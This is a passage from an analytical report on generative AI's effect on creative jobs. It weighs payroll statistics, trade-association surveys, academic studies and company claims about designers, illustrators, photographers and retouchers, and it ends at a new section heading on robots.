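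Lin also describes a study by Huang, Fu and Ghose of the Chinese site LOFTER. Artists there posted 40 to 50% less after the site added a generator, and they didn't return to their old habits after the site removed it. Competition from the generator can't explain why posting stayed low once it was gone, so protest or mistrust may also explain some of the fall in uploads on other sites, including Pixiv.

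The opposite error is also possible, because an artist can post as often as ever and still lose income. If the estimates for Pixiv are right, established illustrators posted about 10% less and each post drew about 30% fewer bookmarks, so their new work drew roughly 37% fewer bookmarks in total ($0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.63$). Illustrators aren't paid for bookmarks, but they find future subscribers through them. If new subscriptions also fell by 37% and existing subscribers left no faster than before, an illustrator's income would hardly change in the first months, then shrink as fewer new subscribers replaced those who left. The Pixiv data end six months after the launch, too early to show this decline.

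## Evidence from payrolls and official statistics

Payroll records cover whole countries rather than one website, and they count paid jobs directly. For individual occupations, the main American source is the survey behind the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). The bureau samples about 1.1 million workplaces and asks how many employees do each kind of work and what they earn. About two-thirds answer, and the bureau estimates figures for the rest from similar workplaces.

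### Graphic designers, photographers and film editors

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 215,930 graphic designers on payrolls in May 2019. Its May 2020 count was 6.7% lower, a fall that had nothing to do with image generators. By 2023, its figures showed that most of the lost jobs had returned. The two latest counts appear in Adobe's *The economic state of creative professions* (2026), a compilation of official figures.

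| May | Graphic designers on US payrolls | Median annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 215,930 | $52,110 |
| 2020 | 201,440 | $53,380 |
| 2023 | 212,720 | $58,910 |
| 2024 | 214,260 | $61,300 |
| 2025 | 197,830 | $62,960 |

The number of jobs fell by 16,430, or 7.7%, between the 2024 and 2025 estimates, far more than sampling error would produce (the standard error in 2023 was 0.7%). It is much harder to say when those jobs went, because each estimate pools six half-yearly survey rounds. The 2025 estimate includes answers from as far back as November 2022. It replaced the rounds of November 2021 and May 2022 with those of November 2024 and May 2025. If the bureau simply averaged the six rounds, the two new ones would need to contain about 23% fewer designers than the two they replaced to produce that fall. The bureau's actual method responds faster, because it scales the answers to recent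 headcounts in each industry, but some of the loss recorded for 2025 probably happened in 2023 or 2024.

The rounds that dropped out also came from the hiring boom after the pandemic, before the public could use image generators. The 7.7% therefore combines any effect of AI with the effect of the boom ending.

Designers' median pay rose 21% between 2019 and 2025, while consumer prices rose by about a quarter. Photographers' pay fell slightly further behind prices. Their median rose 17%, from $36,280 in 2019 to $42,520 in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, while prices rose by more than a fifth. The number of photographers on payrolls hardly changed over the same period, going from 50,620 to about 51,000.

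In May 2025 there were 25,610 film and video editors. Their median pay was $75,420, which was 10.1% lower than ten years before, after inflation. Fine artists, a group that includes illustrators, had the worst recent year of any occupation in Adobe's compilation. Their median pay fell from $60,560 to $55,490, a drop of 8.4% before inflation. Cheap generated pictures could have caused this, but the group has only 11,220 employees, so its median fluctuates, and its real pay had already peaked around 2021.

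### The workers outside the count

The payroll survey leaves out the self-employed. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, photographers held 151,200 jobs in 2024, and 66% of them worked for themselves. The bureau's employment projections include self-employed workers, so comparing the projections' starting figures with the payroll count shows roughly how much of each occupation the survey misses.

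| Occupation | All jobs, 2024 | On payrolls | Share outside the payroll count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographers | 151,200 | about 51,000 | 66% |
| Special effects artists and animators | 57,100 | 19,970 | 65% |
| Art directors | 135,000 | 53,070 | 61% |
| Fine artists, including illustrators | 26,500 | 11,220 | 58% |
| Film and video editors | 43,500 | 25,610 | 41% |
| Graphic designers | 265,900 | 214,260 | 19% |

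(The payroll figures are for 2024 for photographers and graphic designers and for May 2025 for the others. The projections also define jobs a little more broadly, so not everyone in the last column is a freelancer.)

Payroll figures can understate or overstate lost work. If a web shop stops sending photographs to a freelance retoucher because software does the work, no payroll changes. AI could therefore do a good deal of harm to photographers before the official count changed. If an agency dismisses its retoucher and then buys the same hours from her as a freelancer, the payroll count falls by one although she is still doing the work.

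Retouchers are almost impossible to identify in the survey, even when they have jobs, because it counts them among graphic designers, photographers and photo-lab workers. The survey also leaves out catalogue work done in Asia, so no American statistic changed when The KOW Company in Dhaka cut its staff, although part of its work may well have come from American shops.

### Photo labs and page layout

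Software and digital cameras have already shrunk two neighbouring trades. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* lists 52,290 photo-processing machine operators, excluding a separate group of process workers in the same industry. The bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011* lists only 50,570 for the two groups combined. Vault's *Photographic Laboratory Workers*, a careers page that draws on official data from about 2019, gives approximately 11,940. By about 2024, the O*NET category that covers these workers and some photo editors was down to 5,550, a fall of 89% from 2011.

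The decline was about 16% a year before 2019 and about 14% a year afterwards, so image generators didn't speed it up. Nearly all of the decline was due to the end of film.

As photo labs cut jobs, the typical worker's pay rose from $10.99 an hour in 2011, or about $22,900 for a full year, to $40,100 by about 2024. That is a 75% increase, while prices rose by about 40%. Pay probably rose because the low-paid machine jobs disappeared first and the specialists stayed, much as Autor and Thompson found for accounting clerks. Median pay among designers could therefore rise even if AI were displacing them.

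In their careers handbook of about 2004, government forecasters predicted that the same O*NET category would see "little or no employment growth" as digital photography became commonplace. They identified the right technology but underestimated the job losses by tens of thousands.

Desktop publishers, who lay out pages for print and screen, are a closer parallel to retouchers because people still need laid-out pages, whereas they stopped ordering prints from film. The work moved to designers and office staff who had the software on their own computers, just as the product managers in Figma's trial became able to build a comment panel themselves. Employers had 3,350 desktop publishers on their payrolls in May 2025, down from 4,000 a year earlier. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fastest declining occupations*, which includes the self-employed, projects that employment will fall by a further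 14.5% by 2035 for desktop publishers and by 15.3% for prepress technicians, who do some of the retouching in advertising.

In 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its ten-year employment projection for graphic designers from 2.1% growth to a 1.7% decline, according to *Art Director Job Outlook* (2026) from WageDex, a site that republishes the official figures. The projection for animators went from 1.6% growth to a 0.3% decline, while art directors stayed at 4.2% growth. The bureau writes in *Employment Projections* (2026) that generative AI "may limit demand for some jobs" in the arts, design and media.

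The projected fall of 1.7% in some 266,000 jobs is about 4,500 jobs over a decade. The payroll count fell by more than three times as many in its latest year. The bureau says it generally adjusts for new technology conservatively, for example when there is convincing evidence of a long-term change. This caution made its projections for photo labs very inaccurate. But one bad year that includes the end of a hiring boom isn't a trend, so the projection could also turn out to be too gloomy.

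### Two hundred thousand creative jobs

In September 2026 the data journalist Joseph Politano added up the bureau's payroll figures for American media and creative industries and found that they had lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years, almost 50,000 of them in the last year. He found losses of similar depth and length only around the recessions of 2001 and 2008. Wilkins (2026) reported the count for the technology site Futurism in *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows* and blamed AI for much of the loss.

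The figures can't support that headline because they count jobs by industry and don't show which employers use AI. The pace of the losses gives it little support either. Image and video models improved greatly between 2022 and 2026, so if they were the main cause, the losses should have accelerated. But the last year's loss was slightly below the four-year average of about 50,000 a year.

Film, television and music account for a large part of the total. Axios (2026) reports that the US information sector, which also includes telecoms and data processing, has lost 370,000 jobs since its 2022 peak, roughly a third of them (about 120,000) in film and sound recording. That is about three-fifths of Politano's total if he counted the same companies. Streaming services had spent heavily on new programmes that subscriptions didn't cover, and then cut back. Production also moved abroad, and studios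 merged. UC San Diego describes 2,000 layoffs at Paramount in 2025 after Skydance took it over, with many more likely if Paramount absorbs Warner Bros. Discovery.

Two other possible causes fit the timing less well. The Hollywood strikes ended in the autumn of 2023, so they explain a deep dip that year but not continuing losses in 2026, unless the studios took the opportunity to make permanent cuts. Interest rates rose steeply from March 2022 to July 2023, which made borrowing more expensive for studios and start-ups, but the jobs didn't come back after the Federal Reserve began cutting rates in September 2024.

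Advertising is the industry closest to image editing, and its job losses so far are small. EMARKETER's *Ad industry jobs fall by 6,900* (2026) reports that US employment in advertising and public relations fell 1.4%, from 482,900 in August 2025 to 476,000 a year later. One merger may explain a good part of the fall. When the agency group Omnicom bought its rival IPG, they had 128,200 employees together, and Ad Age's *What to know and do if you've been laid off* (2025) reports that the merged company expected to keep 105,000. Those 23,200 jobs are spread around the world, and it is unclear how many were in the US.

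British figures are less usable. Reports of the staff census run by the Institute of Practitioners in Advertising, the UK agencies' trade body, have given two different falls in staff numbers, one of 14.3% and one of 6.8% (from 26,787 people to 24,963). The two may describe different groups, such as creative agencies and all agencies, but until that is clear, neither is a reliable measure of what happened to British designers.

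Graphic design is the part of Politano's count that the usual explanations account for least, since designers don't depend much on streaming. Some do depend on print, though. In 2019, printing firms employed 19,910 designers and publishers of newspapers, magazines and books another 13,720, together 16% of the occupation. If those two industries had each cut a fifth of their designers since then, the occupation would have shrunk by about 3% even without AI. It has actually shrunk by 8.4%, so AI could account for some of the remainder, but the counts alone can't show how much.

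### The Californian argument that AI isn't to blame

*Creative Disruption* (2026), written by the economists Patrick Adler and Taner Osman for Otis College, a Los Angeles art school, makes the most developed case against blaming AI for job losses. Adler and Osman conclude flatly that AI isn't responsible for the decline in California's creative industries, which fell from 848,000 jobs in late 2022 to about 734,000 in 2025. Film, television and sound lost 29.6% of their jobs, and traditional media lost 33.8%.

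The study found that the quarter of creative occupations most exposed to AI, on three different exposure scores, had grown faster than jobs in the rest of the economy. Actors and dancers, who are much less exposed, lost jobs. If AI were destroying jobs, we would expect the most exposed occupations to have shrunk most.

This is decent evidence against a general collapse of creative work, but weak evidence about image work. One of the three scores, from Eloundou and colleagues, was built around text, and the exposed group includes software developers. Suppose the group has 60 developers, 20 writers and 20 designers. If the number of developers grows by 10% and the numbers of writers and designers each fall by 10%, the group grows to 102 people, even though two writers and two designers have lost their jobs.

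Adler and Osman then split California's losses into three parts, a method called shift-share analysis. For an industry with $E$ jobs in the state at the start,

$$\Delta E = E\,g + E\,(g_i - g) + E\,(r_i - g_i),$$

where $g$ is the growth of all US employment, $g_i$ is the industry's growth across the US and $r_i$ is its growth in California. Take an industry with 1,000 Californian jobs. If US employment grows 2%, the industry shrinks 6% nationwide and its Californian branch shrinks 13%, the three parts are +20, −80 and −70, which add up to the 130 jobs lost. For the whole creative economy, Adler and Osman attribute half of the 114,000 lost jobs to industry trends and the other half, 57,000, to conditions in California.

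They plotted the Californian part against each industry's exposure to AI and found no relationship. They attributed the state's losses to high costs (housing costs over 50% more than the national average), the end of the streaming boom, and advertisers' move to shorter, cheaper formats.

But this test covers only the Californian part. If AI had cost designers their jobs equally in every state, the loss would appear in the industry part, the −80 in the example, and the plot would not show it. Adler and Osman's own figures make a special Californian effect unlikely, since about 21% of the state's businesses used AI in late 2025, compared with 20% nationally. The sector figures also don't add up. The four largest Californian losses they list come to 17,100, and if none of the other five sectors lost more than 4,000, the total can't exceed 37,100.

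The figures on AI use don't show that AI caused the decline either. Nationally, 46% of publishing firms and 43% of film and sound firms reported using AI, about twice the average, and these industries shrank most. But the question covers any business use, and several studios told Adler and Osman that they used AI mainly for email, billing and similar office work.

The two also interviewed more than 20 people in visual effects, animation, editing and software. None said AI had replaced a whole role. In one television production, 15 artists spent their time repairing AI output, which eliminated the savings. Yet one video editor said, "We don't have a budget for an assistant editor anymore", and was pointed to AI tools instead. That counts as a lost job, even if the employer cut the budget before considering AI.

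Otis College's evidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion than its headline. Most of California's job losses have good explanations other than AI, particularly in film. The college's data are too coarse to show whether AI has reduced work for the state's designers and retouchers.

### Comparing more and less exposed artists

Makridis (2025), in *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, compares artistic occupations with one another instead of whole industries. The method is a version of difference-in-differences called an event study. In its standard form,

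$$y_{ot} = \alpha_o + \gamma_t + \sum_k \beta_k\,\big(E_o \times \mathbf{1}[t=k]\big) + \varepsilon_{ot},$$

where $y_{ot}$ is the logarithm of earnings or employment in occupation $o$ and year $t$, $E_o$ is the occupation's exposure score, $\alpha_o$ and $\gamma_t$ absorb fixed differences between occupations and years, and $\varepsilon_{ot}$ is what remains unexplained. Each $\beta_k$ shows how far exposed occupations had pulled away by year $k$. If $\beta_{2023}$ were −0.10, an occupation with a score of 0.6 would have lost about 5% in earnings relative to one with a score of 0.1.

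Makridis used the bureau's occupational survey and the American Community Survey, a household survey that includes the self-employed, for 2017 to 2024. Through 2023, the estimates for earnings were close to zero, and in some versions slightly positive. The employment results were less stable, and only some versions show weaker growth for exposed occupations in 2023. Hours responded more clearly than earnings, which could mean that artists were producing more drafts and revisions without more pay. In a separate Gallup panel, artists seemed to use AI mostly for ideas and support tasks.

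The finding that pay didn't collapse is believable, but the study was unlikely to detect damage to image work. Its exposure scores are text-based, so illustrators who lost clients to Midjourney could easily count as less exposed, which would hide the effect. The occupational survey is also slow to show changes, because its May 2023 estimate pools six rounds, only the last of which came after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Household data don't have that delay, but they cover few artists in any one occupation.

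### Hiring slows before anyone loses a job

An employer who thinks software can do part of a designer's work can test this at little expense by leaving the next vacancy unfilled. Dismissing someone means paying severance and losing goodwill, and is hard to reverse if the software performs worse than expected. So if AI displaces employees, the first sign should be fewer openings, as at KOW.

Employment can shrink considerably when employers don't replace everyone who leaves. The bureau previously projected about 20,000 openings for graphic designers each year, of which about 19,400 came from people changing occupation or leaving work altogether. Those departures amount to 7.3% of the occupation each year. If employers filled only half of those places, employment would fall by about 3.7% a year without layoffs, and the number of newcomers would fall by half. The new projections put annual openings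 at 16,000.

Unfilled vacancies also distort pay figures. Suppose a studio has five designers who earn $45,000, $50,000, $60,000, $70,000 and $90,000. If the two lowest-paid designers leave and the studio replaces them with software, median pay rises from $60,000 to $70,000, although nobody got a raise. A similar effect may explain the latest official figures, in which designers' median pay rose 2.7% in the year that their number fell 7.7%.

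Young workers are therefore the group to watch. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but did not find displacement across the workforce as a whole. A slowdown in hiring would produce this pattern, although a slump in industries that recruit many graduates could produce a similar one.

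The 19% gap is for the most exposed occupations combined, not for young designers specifically. If the gap were the same in design, it would barely change total design employment. For example, if one designer in ten were under 26, losing 19% of them would shrink the occupation by about 2%, roughly a quarter of the fall that the payroll survey recorded in its latest year.

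## What workers and firms report

Most photographers and illustrators work for themselves, so payroll counts leave them out. Trade associations have surveyed them, and many say they have already lost work to AI. A few firms have also described what they save by making pictures with AI. None of these accounts has a comparison group, so their reliability depends heavily on who chose to answer and what they could know.

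### Illustrators who say they lost work

In a 2026 survey by the Association of Illustrators, a British trade body, 46% of the 549 respondents said they had lost work because a client chose to use generative AI, compared with 32% in 2025. The 2025 survey involved 5,000 people, according to *AI冲击插画行业* (2026), a summary by the Beijing newspaper 新京报 of coverage in The Bookseller.

The 46% comes from 549 replies, so its margin of error is about four points either way. Who decided to reply is a bigger source of uncertainty. The Association of Illustrators opens its invitation, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, with a list of harms, such as reduced fees and shorter deadlines, and says it will use the data in its campaigns. It also asks illustrators whom AI hasn't affected to take part, but they have less reason to spend ten minutes on the survey.

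Suppose illustrators who have lost work to AI are $k$ times as likely to reply as the others. If a share $s$ of the replies report a loss, the share among all illustrators is

$$p = \frac{s}{s + k(1-s)}$$

With $k = 3$, the 46% falls to 22% and the 32% to 14%. Because $k$ is unknown, the true shares could be far below the reported ones. The evidence for a rise is stronger. If the true share among all illustrators had not changed, $k$ would have to be 1.8 times as large in 2026 as in 2025 to produce the reported rise. That is possible, because the later survey reached about a ninth as many people and the most affected may be the most willing to answer twice, but it would be a big change for one year.

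The mix of respondents doesn't explain the whole rise either. In the 2026 survey, 60% of illustrators who consider themselves part of a marginalised group reported losing work to AI, compared with 36% of the rest. Even without the first group, the 2026 figure would have been 36%, above the 32% reported in 2025.

Nor does the wording seem to be the cause. Newswav's *Nearly three quarters of musicians fear AI will threaten their careers* describes the earlier result as illustrators "losing commissions or having projects cancelled", which is slightly broader than losing work to a client's choice of AI and should have attracted more yeses, not fewer. An older survey, by the Society of Authors in January 2024, fits the same upward path. According to downthetubes' *Society of Authors survey reveals a third of translators* (2024), about a quarter of illustrators had lost work to AI by then. (The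 society received nearly 800 replies, from illustrators, writers and translators together.)

The yearly rise in this share may mean less than it seems to, though, because people may be answering for their whole career. If so, someone who lost one job in 2023 still counts in 2026, and the share cannot fall as long as the same people reply. The increase from 32% to 46% would then mean that about a fifth of the previously unaffected illustrators (14/68) lost their first job to AI within a year.

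### Can an illustrator know why the client left?

Clients who stop hiring an illustrator seldom say why. Suppose that, of 100 illustrators, 30 have lost a job to AI and another 30 have lost one because the client's budget shrank. If half of the first group realise what happened and a third of the second group wrongly blame AI, 25 people will report losing work to AI. If two-thirds of the second group blame it, 35 will. The reported number can therefore be too low or too high, and the survey doesn't show which. The association warned that a weak economy and a long squeeze on creative budgets were also hurting illustrators.

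Illustrators' answers about what clients sent them or asked of them are the more reliable part of the 2026 survey, because they don't require guessing at a client's motives. Of those surveyed, 62% had received AI-generated pictures in a client's brief or mood board (a collage that shows the look the client wants), and 36% had been asked to copy, alter or redraw an AI picture. The survey also found that 31% had faced pressure to accept lower fees and 27% to accept shorter deadlines.

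Workers also describe changes short of outright replacement. An illustrator who redraws a generated picture still gets paid, but the client has already chosen the composition and style, which used to be part of what she sold. The survey records pressure on fees but not the amounts, so it doesn't show whether she earns less for this work.

More than half of the respondents said their income from illustration had fallen over the previous 12 months, and for 22% it had fallen by more than half. Among those who knew they had lost work to AI and could estimate its value, more than half put the loss at £2,500 or more and nearly a quarter at £10,000 or more. These figures exclude people who couldn't give an estimate, and a large lost commission is presumably easier to remember and price than several small ones.

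### Six hundred photographers, or 129?

The Association of Photographers, another British trade body, published a survey in January 2026 in which 58% of respondents said they had lost commissioned work to generative AI services, the same share as a year earlier. Those who gave an amount reported an average loss of £34,900, up 142% from £14,400. Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work* (2026) reports around 600 replies, equal to 20% of the association's 3,000 members.

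The published numbers suggest a much smaller survey. Videomaker reports seven results to one decimal place, and all seven are consistent with 129 respondents. For example, 127 of 129 is 98.4%, 116 of 129 is 89.9% and 91 of 129 is 70.5%. The figures for pictures that members licensed to clients also indicate the survey's size. Videomaker gives the average per person and PhotoWorkout's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to AI* (2026) gives the totals, so dividing a total by the matching average gives the number of people who answered.

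| Commissioned images licensed | 2025 survey | 2026 survey | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average per person | 10,500 | 4,800 | −54% |
| Total | 1.8 million | 628,000 | −65% |
| Implied number of people | about 171 | about 131 | −24% |

The association's headline figure is the 65% fall in the total. About a quarter fewer people seem to have answered in 2026, which alone would have cut the total by about a quarter. The average per respondent fell by 54%, which is still a very large drop.

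The two estimates of the sample, 129 and about 131, are so close that the figure of 600 is almost certainly wrong. The Association of Photographers' press release, *Brave New World?* (2026), includes students, agencies and businesses among the 3,000 members, so the 20% may refer to a smaller group of about 650 working photographers. With 129 replies, the 58% could be off by eight or nine points through chance alone, so the true share may have changed quite a bit between the two years.

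The average loss comes from fewer people still. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* gives the total loss as "£1,012 million", which at £34,900 each would require 29,000 photographers. If the total is £1.012 million, it requires only 29 of the roughly 75 who said they had lost work. With so few people, the average depends heavily on a handful of large commissions. If 25 of the 29 had lost the previous year's £14,400 and the other four about £163,000 each, the average would be £34,900, but the typical photographer's loss would not have changed.

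PhotoWorkout multiplies the average loss of £34,900 by the association's 3,000 members to get a total loss of £104.7 million, which assumes that every member, including students and agencies, lost that much. The press release makes a worse mistake by describing a 142% rise in reported losses as income being "down by 142%", when income cannot fall by more than 100%.

### How income can rise while most people lose work

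PetaPixel reports that respondents' income in the same survey rose by 10% from the year before. This doesn't contradict the 58% figure for lost commissions, because a respondent can lose a commission and still earn more over the year.

First, the same photographer can both lose and gain work. If she earns £40,000, loses a £5,000 commission to an image generator and finds £9,000 of other work, her income rises 10%, but she will truthfully answer that she has lost work to AI.

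Average earnings can also rise when most workers earn less. For example, ten photographers might each earn £40,000 at first. If six lose commissions and then earn £36,000, while the other four earn £56,000, the average rises to £44,000, again up 10%.

Another possible explanation is that the people who did worst have stopped answering the survey. Suppose five of ten photographers earn £20,000 and the other five earn £50,000, for an average of £35,000. If two of the lower earners give up the trade and leave the association, the average among the remaining eight is £38,750, nearly 11% higher, even though nobody earns more. This is plausible because the number of respondents seems to have dropped by about a quarter.

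The three cases have very different implications for photographers. To tell the cases apart, the association would have to follow the same people each year and find out what happened to those who stopped replying. Even then, it would not know what they would have earned without AI. The photographer whose earnings rose by £4,000 might have gained £9,000 without it.

The photographers' and illustrators' associations and three other organisations launched a joint report in London in January 2026, and they are lobbying Parliament over AI companies' use of their members' pictures. That gives them a reason to choose the most striking figure from each survey, such as a 65% fall instead of a 54% one, but it doesn't make the members' answers false.

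### Surveys that disagree about who uses AI

Two surveys of creative workers, both from about the past year, found very different rates of AI use, depending on where researchers looked for respondents. In a survey of 378 professional visual artists, 85% never used generative AI in their work (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026, *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*). In a survey of 1,033 creatives by Envato, which sells templates and stock images to designers, 58% used AI every day (reported in May, 2026, *Creatives use AI daily, but few are earning more from it*).

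Jiang and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, checked more carefully than most that their respondents were real artists. They recruited 35 through a professional convention and trusted contacts, and asked the other 343, whom they found online, for evidence such as a portfolio. But these checks did not address which artists chose to take part. The first author, who is also an illustrator, had artists in their own network share the invitation on sites such as Bluesky and Tumblr. The survey was unpaid and was presented as a study of AI's impact on the workplace. Of the respondents, 99% disliked generative AI, 92% of them strongly. The researchers acknowledge that artists with stronger and more negative views may be over-represented.

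Ninety percent of the artists said AI had reduced their opportunities for income, while 54% said it had reduced their income itself and 43% were neutral about its effect on income. The gap between opportunities and income may partly reflect losses still to come and partly fear about the future. Three quarters said AI had reduced their job security or the stability of their clientele. A third said they now faced shorter deadlines, and 65% had seen no change in deadlines.

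The written comments suggest that pressure to use AI came mainly from employers. One respondent's boss had told staff that anyone who wanted a future in the company needed to embrace it. Freelancers' clients, by contrast, mostly discouraged AI because of worries about copyright, quality and reputation, and a few artists had attracted clients because they don't use it.

Envato has a commercial interest in this result, since it would like designers to see AI as normal. Still, only one in four of its respondents reported any financial gain, and over half didn't tell clients that they used AI. Hiding it should help designers keep the benefit, because clients who don't know that the work took less time have no reason to ask for a lower price. The small share reporting gains suggests that designers mostly spent the saved time on other things, such as extra revisions or pitches, or didn't have enough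 additional work to fill it.

Following the same people over time gets around some of these problems. According to *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI*, artists who use AI often report both higher job satisfaction and more burnout. That link shrinks considerably once the analysis accounts for stable differences between individuals. The people who take up AI were already different, perhaps because they hold more demanding jobs, and anyone relying on a one-off survey would attribute the differences in satisfaction and burnout to the software.

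### Adobe's job adverts

The most optimistic report is *The Future of Creative Work* (2026) from Adobe, which makes Photoshop. It concludes that AI is redistributing creative work rather than replacing workers. Its main evidence on jobs is that US adverts for creative professionals rose 8%, from roughly 10,500 in September 2025 to 11,300 in April 2026.

Adobe took the September adverts from Indeed, Behance and Dribbble. Indeed then changed its policy, so Adobe got the April adverts from Revelio Labs, a company that collects employment data. If Revelio gathers adverts from more sites, or sorts them differently, it could have found 8% more with no change in hiring. Hiring is also seasonal, and the comparison runs from autumn to spring. Adobe acknowledges the change of source and says the report does not predict long-term employment, but the report's first key finding is still "Creative hiring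 is up".

Even if the counts were comparable, about four-fifths of the growth would be in adverts that ask for AI skills. These rose from 10% to 15% of the total, or from about 1,050 to 1,695. All other adverts rose by less than 2%, from 9,450 to about 9,605. Adverts can also rise while employment falls, if employers are replacing staff or advertising jobs they don't fill.

In April 2026, Adobe surveyed 1,433 creative professionals and hobbyists in the US and UK without telling them who was asking. Among working creatives, 85.6% were positive about AI, but 46.2% of the American professionals and 51.2% of the British ones also called it a threat to their profession. A designer can like a tool that saves her an hour and still expect to lose clients because of it. Adobe's summary says that 84.8% "feel positively about AI", but the body of the report shows that this figure was about brainstorming,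 the task with the highest score in the survey.

According to Adobe, 57.6% of American photo professionals made substantial use of generative AI to remove distracting things from backgrounds, 50.0% to combine several pictures and 45.1% to retouch colour and tone. Only 8.1% used it when setting up cameras and lights. Some of this editing is work the photographers used to do themselves, so AI saves them time. Some is work they would have sent to a retoucher, who loses a customer even though no company has dismissed anyone. Adobe's figures don't show how much of the editing is of each kind.

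Adobe also found many would-be competitors. It surveyed 300 people in each of 11 countries, screening for adults who were training to move into creative work within two years. Based on the share of Americans who passed the screening, Adobe estimates that 12 million Americans are doing this, about three times the number of working professionals and creative students combined. Of those surveyed, 93% were switching from other kinds of work and 77% considered AI very important to their plans. Most will probably never make the move, but if one in ten did, they would add 30% to the existing pool of professionals and students, and prices for ordinary design work would fall even if clients wanted somewhat more of it.

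### "I can do this with AI, too"

The availability of AI can lower what clients offer freelancers, even when the freelancers still do the work. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers between May and August 2025, 11 of them in design and media. Israt Jahan (a pseudonym), who sells social media marketing and design, said that when she asks clients why they offer less than her price, they reply, "I can do this with AI, too."

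She can't check whether that's true. Suppose she asks $20 and the client offers $12. If she refuses, there is some chance $q$ that the client was bluffing and will pay the full price. Leaving aside the value of her time, she does better on average by accepting whenever

$$12 > 20\,q,$$

so whenever she thinks the chance of a bluff is below 60%. The better image generators get, the more believable the claim becomes, including from clients who have never opened one. A client with a poor result from the software can use the same line. Exposure scores and tests of AI's work would both miss this loss, because they ask whether the software can do the task.

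Another freelancer said his peers had an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than five dollars, but people were now charging one, two or three. He blamed inexperienced newcomers first, then AI and template services such as Canva. These causes are hard to separate, because that software may well be what allows newcomers to offer a logo for a dollar.

Of the 30, 21 used generative AI in their own work, 16 said it was replacing freelance work, and 13 were in both groups. Most of the 16 expected it to affect other people, such as beginners, people doing basic tasks or people in another line of work. One web developer, for example, said AI was very bad for graphic design. Hasan describes an "adoption bind" in which each freelancer adopts AI to stay competitive, but clients and rivals have the same tools, so tasks take everyone less time and prices fall.

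The idea is plausible, and it matches the earlier finding that the premium Upwork buyers pay for experience has shrunk in occupations exposed to language models. But the interviews support it only weakly. Only three people described price pressure directly, and none said that their own use of AI had lowered their prices. Hasan recruited mainly through personal networks and Facebook groups, and 25 of the 30 participants were students. Participants also needed an active profile, which excluded anyone AI had already driven out of the market. Hasan presents the bind as a proposition for others to test, and suggests tracking the price of the same type of job over time.

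### What Klarna and Zalando saved

Reuters reported in May 2024 that Klarna, a Swedish payments company, expected AI to save it $10 million a year in marketing, including $6 million on producing images. Klarna said that a new image took seven days instead of six weeks, and that it had generated more than 1,000 images in three months.

A saving of $6 million a year is $1.5 million a quarter, or about $1,500 for each of those images. That is plausible for pictures that would have needed a photo shoot, but far too high for pictures that Klarna would otherwise have licensed from a stock library for a few dollars. If Klarna would never have commissioned some of the images at the old price, it saved nothing on those, and photographers lost no work.

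Most of the $6 million that Klarna stopped spending on images would have gone to outside photographers, agencies and image libraries, so any jobs lost there would not appear as job cuts at Klarna. At $60,000 a year each, $6 million could pay for 100 people, but the actual number was probably lower because part of the money would have gone on studio hire, travel and licences.

The Guardian reported in November 2025 that Klarna's own staff had fallen from 5,527 to 2,907 since 2022, mostly because the company didn't replace people who left. The figures cover staff of every kind, so the reduction can't be added to the savings on images. In 2025 Klarna's chief executive said that cost-cutting had hurt the quality of customer service, and the company began recruiting people for that work again. That change has little to do with making images, though critics have cited it as proof that Klarna's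 AI savings were illusory.

Zalando, a German online fashion retailer, told Reuters in May 2025 that AI had cut the time to produce campaign images to three or four days, from six to eight weeks, and the cost by 90%. About 70% of its editorial campaign images in the last quarter of 2024 were AI-generated. These images set a mood for a trend and don't have to show a particular garment accurately, so a generator's small errors matter less.

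At a tenth of the cost per image, Zalando would have to make ten times as many images to spend what it did before. Even then, the money would go to different people, because a fashion shoot pays a photographer, a stylist, a make-up artist and a retoucher for the day, while a generated campaign pays for software and the people who direct it. Outsiders can't check either company's figure, and both companies had a reason to make the savings sound large, because Klarna was preparing to sell its shares to the public and Zalando's investors wanted lower costs.

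### Dismissals at a game studio

Rest of World, a news site that covers technology outside the West, reported in April 2023 that a game studio in Chongqing, China, had dismissed five of its 15 character illustrators that year. One illustrator there said that two people might be able to do the work of ten. A freelancer said that companies now offered her a tenth of her usual rate to fix AI-generated pictures.

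If two people could do the work of ten, the studio would have needed only three of its 15 illustrators, but it kept ten. It may have had more orders to fill, or the claim may have described only the fastest steps of the job, such as sketching a first version of a character. Still, the studio cut a third of the department within a few months of the software's arrival, which is a very large cut.

A recruiter quoted in the same report estimated that illustrator vacancies in the industry had fallen by about 70% in a year. Regulation and a slow economy had also been hurting Chinese game companies, so AI can explain only part of the drop. Around the same time, orders for character drawings were multiplying on the commissioning site Mihuashi, mostly from individuals with small budgets. Artists who lost studio jobs could therefore find work there, but would probably earn less.

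### Retouching studios in Bangladesh

Firms that retouch photographs for foreign shops use AI and are also among the first it could replace. The KOW Company in Dhaka went from 650 staff to 550 while its capacity grew. At the old output per person, the new capacity would have required 1,040 people. If orders had filled that capacity, the firm would have needed about 490 fewer workers because of software. Only 100 of those would appear as a reduction in staff, and the other 390 would be people it never hired.

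Low wages protect these studios for a while. One AI attempt at a retouch costs 27 cents by the earlier estimate, so a shop that pays $10 for the job by hand should try the software even if it rarely succeeds. If a studio in Dhaka does the job for 50 cents, the shop should try the software only if it succeeds more than 54% of the time.

The same low wages make Dhaka a good place to run the software. If a checker there earns $2 an hour, half a minute of checking adds less than two cents to the ten cents of computing, so an attempt costs about 12 cents instead of 27. The studio can keep undercutting the shop's own staff, with fewer people per image, as long as someone has to check each image. If the images no longer need checking, an attempt costs ten cents anywhere, and the shop has no reason to send the files to Bangladesh.

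## Robots and skilled manual trades

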